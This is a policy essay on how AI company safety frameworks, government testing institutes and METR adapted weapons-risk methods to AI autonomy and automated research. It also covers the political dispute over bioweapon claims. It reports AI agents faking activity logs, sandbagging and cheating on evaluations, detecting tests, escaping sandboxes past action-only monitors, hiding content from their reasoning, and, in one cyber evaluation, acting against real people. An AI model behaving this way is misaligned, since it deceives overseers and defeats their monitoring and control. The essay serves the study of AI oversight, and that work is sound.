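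A sceptic could say the companies changed their rules as models came close to triggering them. Anthropic has a fair answer, since it says it set the 2023 threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threat, and automated AI research probably is the more serious danger. OpenAI's decision to move the undermining of safeguards to its research list looks worse in hindsight, because the agents that faked parts of their activity logs in the summer of 2026 were doing something close to that.

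### What carried over from weapons

The assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, sorts safeguards by what they do. Containment keeps a model's weights inside the company, guarding against both theft and the model copying itself out. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, stop customers from misusing the model. Assurance processes produce evidence that a model is safe when the other two are not enough.

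A change that Anthropic made in May 2025 shows how little containment helps with some autonomy risks, even though containment seems a natural link between rules for weapons and rules for autonomy. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that weapons harm was more likely to come from a trick that unlocked the model for many users than from theft. For its first threshold on automated AI research, the threat was generally that AI systems would sabotage the company's work from inside. A model with access to the company's code could do that without stealing its own weights. Tight security still matters against hostile states.

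Filters, which screen conversations for dangerous knowledge, carry over least to autonomy, because a model could quietly weaken its successor's safety training without discussing anything the filters look for. Even for weapons, Anthropic's filters were less dependable than the company had thought. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, notes that the company disclosed a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months.

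Regular testing carried over to autonomy more easily, though with a new weakness. Weapons tests have become fairly standard. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the one Amazon used. The team defined non-experts by the college courses they had taken. One group of participants planned an attack with the model, another used a search engine, and a third drafted a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The team had decided in advance what would count as material uplift, and it confirmed such uplift only for radiological weapons.

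A model might do badly on purpose in any such test, so testers have had to add checks that did not come from biosecurity. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to search the model's reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that such underperformance was unlikely, although the review caught the model cheating in many cases. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist meant to show that the results were not misleading.

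The practice of publishing risk assessments has carried over best. Later in 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on whether its own models might sabotage its work, as practice for duties it expected to have under its safety policy. The company rated the risk as very low and acknowledged that the policy had so far taken effect mainly against human misuse. Since February 2026 its regular Risk Reports have covered misaligned models and automated research alongside weapons. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

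Outside reviewers have publicly disputed companies' conclusions in these reports. In May 2026 METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also begun to accept outside scrutiny. They joined Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. People can learn about a risk from such reports, but publishing one does not restrain a model.

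### Twelve frameworks compared

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. That December, SaferAI researchers published scores for them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion, so an impossible standard is not the only reason for the low scores.

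*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the planned safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research questions instead of the measures they would take. This is the clearest evidence that the template built for weapons did not give companies adequate safeguards for autonomy. A company can write an autonomy threshold quickly, but nobody yet knows how to build a reliable safeguard to go with it.

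The assessment also found faults that affect weapons rules. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Most scored near zero on plans for finding dangers they had not already listed. The researchers link this to the habit of using fixed categories such as CBRN weapons and hacking, and that link gives some support to the claim that focusing on weapons was a distraction. However, the researchers scored whether companies had written a commitment down, and a company may do more or less in practice.

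### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. It now has four thresholds, two for weapons and two for autonomy:

- A model crosses the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential.
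- The threshold for novel weapons concerns well-funded teams. A model crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse.
- The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
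- The threshold for automated research applies when AI can replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It expects to meet the industry standard for non-novel weapons and for misaligned models. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons or automated research, where the standard would probably include security that can withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. The stronger promises therefore cover the easier problem in both weapons and autonomy.

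The third version also changed how Anthropic deals with ambiguous results. Earlier versions attached a list of controls to each safety level. The third calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, because Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company can therefore add protections without first deciding whether a model has crossed one. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and added protections against both.

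That flexibility is useful, but it makes the policy harder to enforce. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. It is also easier to conclude that a model has not crossed the novel-weapons threshold than that it has. Testers need evidence about every stage to show that a model can replace a specialist from design to release, but doubt about a single stage is enough to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed.

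The most disputed change was to Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen. Critics replied that company staff had defended the old promise as a firm one, and that a commitment doesn't bind anyone who can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but it could have made the same argument in 2023, so the critics have reason to discount its next promise.

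Anthropic still promises to delay development if it clearly leads the field and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors can make such a case and its own precautions are weaker. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so the strictest language left in the policy is about autonomy. Crossing a weapons threshold no longer triggers a promise to delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

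### When AI speeds up AI research

Either of two developments would meet the automated-research threshold. The first is models able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely if the trend continued. The pace has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much.

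Doubling the pace is a demanding condition because it can require algorithms to improve at three times their normal rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain. A developer doubles its pace if it achieves two normal years of gains, or 81-fold, in one year. If its computing power still only triples, its algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

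In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much this would require researchers to speed up. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic. She takes algorithmic progress to be two to three times faster than before, and assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Progress then rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Because new ideas also get harder to find, she puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

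Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than double. METR then had unusual access to the company for eleven weeks. It took no payment, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. Its findings are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

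- On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.
- Scores on Anthropic's internal benchmark index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.
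- METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Some of these numbers are above the threshold and others are below it, and outsiders cannot examine the best evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. In 2023, biosecurity researchers had also asked the public to trust secret evidence, but this time an independent group at least saw the evidence and was free to say how much had been redacted.

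METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated that the private version of the August report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra read METR's later assessment and concluded that they had crossed it by November.

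Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend.

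Anthropic had revised the definition twice since February, most recently in July, and admitted that it had been hard to state precisely. The July revision ruled out a case in which AI was helping greatly but overall progress was no faster than before. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected developers to rewrite or ignore any threshold that a model crossed without apparent harm. To its credit, Anthropic declared this threshold met based on a forecast, before it had observed the result in its models.

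### The duties that followed

Both the biological decision of 2025 and the research decision of 2026 were precautionary, but they led to different kinds of obligation.

| | Biological threshold, May 2025 | Research threshold, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous | Anthropic expected future models to double the pace of progress |
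| What the policy called for | Filters on weapons-related requests, stronger protection of model weights, rewards for finding jailbreaks | Central logs of critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats; systematic checks of how models behave; ambitious security research; better in-house attacks on its own safeguards |
| Force of the safeguards | Anthropic had to have them in place before release | Largely public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" |
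| Outside scrutiny | Input from outside experts | Risk Reports reviewed by at least one independent outside party |
| If the safeguards are not ready | No release | Delay only under the conditions about competitors |

The new measures suit the dangers of autonomy better than filters would. The logs are meant to reveal worrying behaviour by AI systems as well as by staff, and the behavioural checks address what a model is inclined to do. The policy also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so reviewers should consider whether a model has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic had to devise these measures for autonomy because the weapons rules contained nothing similar.

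The burden of proof has also shifted. Under the version in force in 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. Because it could not show this, it strengthened its safeguards. Under the current version, the research threshold is met only when Anthropic determines that it is. METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed that threshold would probably have triggered safeguards under the old rule, but it did not under the new one.

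It is also unclear which duties now apply. The required outside review and the promises to delay both depend on Anthropic concluding that a particular model has crossed the threshold, but the November decision was based on models that did not yet exist. On a strict reading, Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without being obliged to hold the review or delay anything. Its filing said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

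Most biological risk begins when customers get the model, so the obvious time for a company to stop is before release. Faster research happens inside the company before any release, and the benchmark scores that reveal it arrive after the work is done. Anthropic told investors in November that it had already once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

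## Did testing bodies set up with weapons in mind learn to test for autonomy?

Companies largely judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it matters whether outsiders can check. Britain and the United States each set up a public testing body in November 2023. The UK AISI planned tests for loss of control from the start, and by 2026 it was publishing far more about AI agents than about chemical and biological weapons. In October 2024, the American institute that became CAISI received an explicit instruction to test for autonomy, but the next administration left autonomy out of the mission it wrote in June 2025. CAISI has since returned to part of the subject through its work on AI agents. A non-profit had tried autonomy tests on GPT-4 before either body existed, so neither had to invent them.

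### What the two institutes were for

In June 2023 the British government's science department had one AI researcher, according to a UK AISI progress report from May 2024. Ministers had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which became UK AISI in November 2023. The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for early tests:

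- dual-use capabilities, meaning help for people who want to do harm, in fields such as biology, chemistry, cybercrime, disinformation and obtaining weapons;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of a model's safeguards and the security of its weights;
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

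So loss of control was part of the British plan before the institute had tested anything. But the best argument for making the institute a public body was the danger from weapons. The department wrote that only governments could test for national security dangers, because the work required very sensitive knowledge. A tester may need secret information to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent is any good, but not to see whether a model can rent a server and copy itself onto it.

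The institute soon acted on the fourth item. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, according to UK AISI's publications index, *Updates on AISI's work*. By August it was planning safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting) for risks from loss of control and autonomy.

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had much less money. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki, puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million. In April 2024 the American institute agreed to test models jointly with the British one, and in August it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. UK AISI later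 expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind and added one with Microsoft.

All of this access is voluntary. The British institute's founding paper gave it no responsibility for release decisions and ruled out certifying any model as safe.

### Autonomy in the 2024 national security memorandum

President Biden's 2023 executive order listed evasion of human control among the risks of AI, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A year later, his administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing among agencies. It directed the American institute to build a lasting ability to test frontier models before release, covering "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy". The institute had 180 days to test at least two models, checking among other things whether they could carry out malicious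 behaviour on their own or automate the development of other models that could.

Autonomy did less well in the more detailed instructions.

| Task | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of at least two models within 180 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance for developers on measuring the capability | Yes | Yes | Not named |
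| Classified tests | A plan from several agencies and a pilot project at the Department of Energy | National Security Agency | No agency named |

The Department of Energy also took charge of nuclear and radiological tests. Some of the imbalance is reasonable, since the government has decades of classified knowledge about pathogens and nerve agents and hardly any about runaway AI. But weapons testing was to have its own facilities, partner agencies and deadlines, while autonomy testing depended on what one small institute could manage.

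The memorandum gives the stepping-stone claim some support, because one sentence required testing for both autonomy and weapons. But Biden's officials were carrying out an earlier order that already named both dangers, rather than extending a weapons programme to a new field. They also had little time, because President Trump took office three months before the 180 days ran out in April 2025.

### Two governments drop the word "safety"

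In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI testing body the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on loss of control. A month later it described its technical work on misuse and loss of control together, and in April it released RepliBench, which tests for the abilities a model would need to replicate itself.

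Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) appeared on 29 May, but five days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute's new name would not include "safety". In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he told the new CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list no longer included system autonomy, or the privacy and discrimination risks that Biden's memorandum had asked the institute to address where appropriate. Lutnick did mention covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems, but only in systems made by adversaries.

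The National (2026) reported that a group of outside organisations advising NIST also dropped "safety" from its name that year, to reflect new goals that included AI adoption. In autumn 2026 President Trump began a campaign to call AI "super intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* CAISI became CAISSI as a result. The center's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the same three risks.

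Observers in 2025 disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie described the core mission as continuing under a new name with bipartisan support. Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a larger shift away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competition.

Weapons work probably helped the American institute survive. According to Axios, the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts earlier in 2025, and both Republicans and Democrats considered it important. Officials who distrusted talk of safety chose hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks worth testing for. But only one of the six duties in Lutnick's statement concerns those risks. Three are mainly about other countries: comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, looking for weaknesses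 in adversaries' systems, and resisting foreign regulation. Competition with China may have helped the institute survive as much as weapons work did.

The written mission also became narrower. The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that a tester can show to an official straight away, and in mid-2025 that fit hacking and weapons advice much better than loss of control. But Britain made almost the same change of name and emphasis, and its work on autonomy grew, so the weapons mandate should not be blamed. Each government's aims and funding for its institute probably mattered more.

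CAISI's publications also cover more than its stated mission. It has written about AI agents that cheat in evaluations, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers tests of agents as well as chatbots. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during agent training and evaluation (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). NIST followed the next month with *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers harm from an AI system's unintended actions, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments on a draft guide. This advice is useful, but it is a smaller commitment than the regular autonomy testing of unreleased models that Biden ordered.

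### How a weapons test differs from an autonomy test

Weapons tests measure what people achieve with a model's help, while autonomy tests measure what the model does alone. Designs vary, but typical tests work like this.

| Step | Weapons uplift test | Autonomy test |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the danger | A type of attacker and a result, such as a novice who makes a virus | A chain of actions, such as getting money, renting a server and copying the model onto it |
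| Find a safe substitute | A harmless organism or a written plan | A sandbox, meaning a closed computer environment with imitation accounts and servers |
| Set up the trial | Assign people at random to work with or without the model | Give the model tools and a goal, then run it many times |
| Draw out the best performance | Turn off refusals and teach participants to use the model | Turn off refusals, improve the tools and allow more computing power |
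| Score the result | Specialists grade the work without knowing who had AI | Software checks each task, and people or other models read the record for cheating |
| Compare | The success rate of people without the model | A fixed threshold, or the time a skilled person needs |

The comparison group makes weapons tests easier to interpret. If graders are too generous, they are generous to both groups, so the difference between the groups may change little. An autonomy test usually has no comparison group, so a sandbox that is easier than the real internet makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

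Testers also have to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. To test its ability, they tell it to copy itself and see how far it gets. To test its tendencies, they give it an ordinary job with an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. In 2026, UK AISI used tests of the second kind to study whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Weapons tests rarely need this distinction, because testers assume the malicious intent comes from a person.

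The worst difficulty arises when a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model would sabotage 10% of real jobs, but it detects 80% of tests and sabotages none of those. Testers would see sabotage in only 2% of runs (10% of the remaining 20%). Thousands more runs would only make the wrong figure more precise. A model could also distort a weapons trial by deliberately giving participants poor advice, but that trial would at least not depend on catching the model misbehaving.

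Testers can make the sandbox more realistic, read the model's written reasoning or examine its internal workings. They can also compare how the model behaves when it appears to be under observation with how it behaves when it doesn't, which restores something like a comparison group. In December 2025 UK AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform.

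Much of the practical groundwork for weapons testing carries over to autonomy testing. Both need access to unreleased models, secure computers, staff who can draw out a model's full abilities, and software that records what the model did. Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI released to the public in 2024, handles both question-and-answer tests and tests of models that use tools. Knowledge of pathogens and experience in running laboratory trials are much less useful for studying a runaway agent.

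Cyber testing resembles autonomy testing more than either resembles biology testing. When UK AISI tests hacking, it often sends an unguided agent through a simulated company network, so the tester already has to build a sandbox and follow a long series of independent actions. The institutes probably learned to test for autonomy mainly through their work on cyberattacks. That makes the stepping-stone claim more plausible for misuse testing in general than for chemical and biological weapons testing in particular.

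### ARC Evals and METR

Autonomy testing also took place outside government. In early 2023 ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested GPT-4 for the abilities it would need to acquire resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown. OpenAI reported that the early versions tested were ineffective at these tasks. The incident Californian legislators later read about, in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight, came from the same exercise.

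METR's best-known later method measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take skilled people. UK AISI has used a similar measure. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

This is strong evidence that autonomy testing did not grow out of weapons testing. ARC Evals, a non-profit, came from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and its tasks required programmers, not biologists. It had begun testing for deception, replication and resistance to intervention months before the British government listed these dangers in November 2023. ARC Evals probably influenced the government more than government teams influenced one another.

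Access to AI companies has not always depended on official status, though a defender of the early focus on weapons would be partly right to answer that a non-profit lacks a government's standing. METR, a non-profit, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic in 2026 and investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, while the public institutes also rely on companies' consent. Governments have a clearer advantage in money, classified knowledge and help from security agencies. UK AISI calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security, and it probably could not have grown so quickly on donations alone.

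### What UK AISI found about autonomy and oversight

The British institute steadily shifted its publications towards agents that misbehave. During 2025 it studied AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its operators, and released software for such experiments. That November it reported on tests for misalignment in three Anthropic models. By February 2026 a fund it runs for outside alignment research had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects. Only two posts in its publications index are labelled as chemistry and biology, both from October 2026. That count understates its weapons work, much of which is probably too sensitive to publish, but the institute's public output has still moved far from its most obvious reason for existing.

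Some of the institute's findings are about the tests themselves. In April 2026 it put OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI has reported a related problem, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

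UK AISI also had an accident that summer. It had given agents internet access for a cyber evaluation because a human attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what the institute changed before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a reassessment of how it designs them.

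The incident exposed a weakness in applying methods for testing misuse to autonomous systems. A tester who thinks of the model as an attacker's tool wants to give it realistic equipment, but that equipment becomes a danger to outsiders if the model may act on its own. Weapons experts already understood containment, since nobody would test a novice's skills with a live pandemic virus, but the institute's cyber evaluation did not apply the same caution strictly enough to software.

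UK AISI had meanwhile been studying whether people would still be able to oversee such systems. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. They warned that it could become harder to audit a model before release, to monitor it in use and to investigate after something goes wrong.

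By December the institute had measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the details:

- Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.
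- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.
- Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, against less than 15% for earlier models.
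- Models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These results concern what models can do when asked, and don't estimate how often a model would try to escape unprompted. They suggest that a monitor should read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, even though the reasoning is becoming less informative.

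Testing a finished model may also come too late. UK AISI observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. It offered to help write technical standards and named its American counterpart as a partner, but said it was not trying to impose requirements. A company whose agents misbehave during training can therefore still decide how much the institute sees.

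## Did contested claims cost safety advocates credibility?

Public testing bodies in Britain and the United States see unreleased models only when companies agree, and changing that would take legislation. Safety advocates therefore need legislators to believe them. Their early claims about bioweapons lost them some trust. In the clearest case, a senior member of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 partly because she saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. But the administration that dropped much of Biden's AI safety policy in 2025 kept bioweapons on its own list of dangers.

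### Politico and the donor network

In October 2023, about two weeks before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the Senate hearing that July and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

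A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such posts. Many of the people Politico interviewed still saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, called the network's concerns speculative and said they drew attention away from bias, privacy and market power.

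This critique can be right even if the bioweapon danger is real. Congress has limited time, and in 2023 there was good evidence that AI systems discriminated against people but none that a chatbot had brought anyone closer to a weapon than a search engine would have.

Some of the unease came from within biosecurity. VentureBeat repeated a remark that an anonymous researcher in the field had made to Politico, calling funders linked to effective altruism "an epic infiltration" of policy circles. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its donors prioritize preventing catastrophes. VentureBeat also reported that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had longstanding ties to the movement and had served until the end of 2023 on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

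Politico's reporting showed who paid whom, which the public had good reason to want to know, but it did not show that the fellows had exaggerated a danger. The network was accused of manufacturing alarm, yet RAND's own trial of January 2024 found no significant uplift, which fits poorly with that accusation.

The reports did have political consequences. In a letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the sender complained that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts for Biden's order and that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The sender also accused RAND of close ties to large technology companies that would benefit.

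Coverage of the story continued after Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* includes a reply from Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI. He said he had followed every ethics rule, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That year its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

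The network became a liability for safety advocates mainly because of its money and access. Opponents would have complained about these even if the bioweapon studies had been perfect, but weak studies made it easier to suggest that donors had bought the conclusions.

### Dean Ball's case for regulating the physical steps

In early 2024, Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* that governments were trying to control the wrong part of the weapon-making process, a critique that did not depend on anyone's motives. Language models learn from the internet, so he doubted that an attacker could learn much from them that a search would not turn up. Making a weapon also takes specialised equipment, practical skill and repeated experiments.

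Ball pointed out that even AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had not removed the need for experiments. A biologist who knows a protein's shape still has to find out how it behaves among the millions of others in a cell. He reasoned that anyone with the skill and equipment to do those experiments probably does not need AI to make a weapon.

He also thought that rules on models would be unenforceable against the people who mattered, since a terrorist would not worry about a fine from the Department of Commerce. Capable models were also getting smaller and cheaper. The French company Mistral had just released an open model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at about a quarter of its size, and a model for designing mRNA sequences had needed only about $1,000 worth of rented computing.

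To keep such tools from every attacker, a government would have to remove models, scientific data and training software from the internet. Ball thought this would take something like China's Great Firewall. He proposed controls on physical steps instead:

- limits on exporting machines that make DNA and RNA;
- compulsory screening of orders for genetic material;
- identity checks on customers of data centres and of "cloud labs", where scientists run experiments by remote command;
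- diplomacy to persuade other countries to do the same.

The 2025 virology test results undercut Ball's doubts about what models know. The Active Site trial suggests that his point about physical work has held up better, though he identified a weakness in it himself. GPT-4 had already carried out experiments through automated laboratories with little human help, so he wanted tight security at such laboratories.

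His remedies are also compatible with rules on models. Biden's order included both screening of genetic material and reporting by AI developers. An attacker who gets past one barrier may fail at the other. The enforcement problem is serious for models whose weights anyone can download, but much less so for models that customers can reach only through the developer's servers.

### Did the warnings protect closed companies from rivals?

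Some supporters of open models suspected that companies that keep their weights secret were using bioweapon warnings to hold back competitors. The suspicion is understandable, because rules designed to stop weapons misuse burden open developers most. Once they publish a model's weights, they cannot filter what people ask the model or withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

A similar charge had become part of national politics by 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump called safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are major donors to AI safety work and were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic has said that effective governance requires more scrutiny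 of every AI company, including itself.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of the rules it supports. OpenAI also keeps its best models closed, yet the Inquirer names it among the backers of the groups attacking Anthropic, so closed developers do not appear to be working together against open ones. A financial interest is a reason to check a company's evidence carefully, but it does not make the evidence wrong.

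Opponents of SB 1047 could also defend open models without accusing anyone of bad faith or disputing the claims about bioweapons. In a coalition letter from June 2024, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and other signatories argued that safety researchers depend on open models, especially to study how models work internally. They feared the bill would limit access to future open models and discourage AI research in California.

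Ball's early articles did not fully explain his motives. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he had entered the field to defend open models because he feared that a few AI companies would become too powerful. In public he had talked more about innovation and the spread of technology, because those arguments made sense to people at the time. Critics suspected that safety advocates were also choosing arguments for their appeal when they talked about terrorists instead of runaway AI.

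### The campaign over SB 1047

Critics questioned the evidence about weapons most directly in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. In early August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, objecting that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons. She thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

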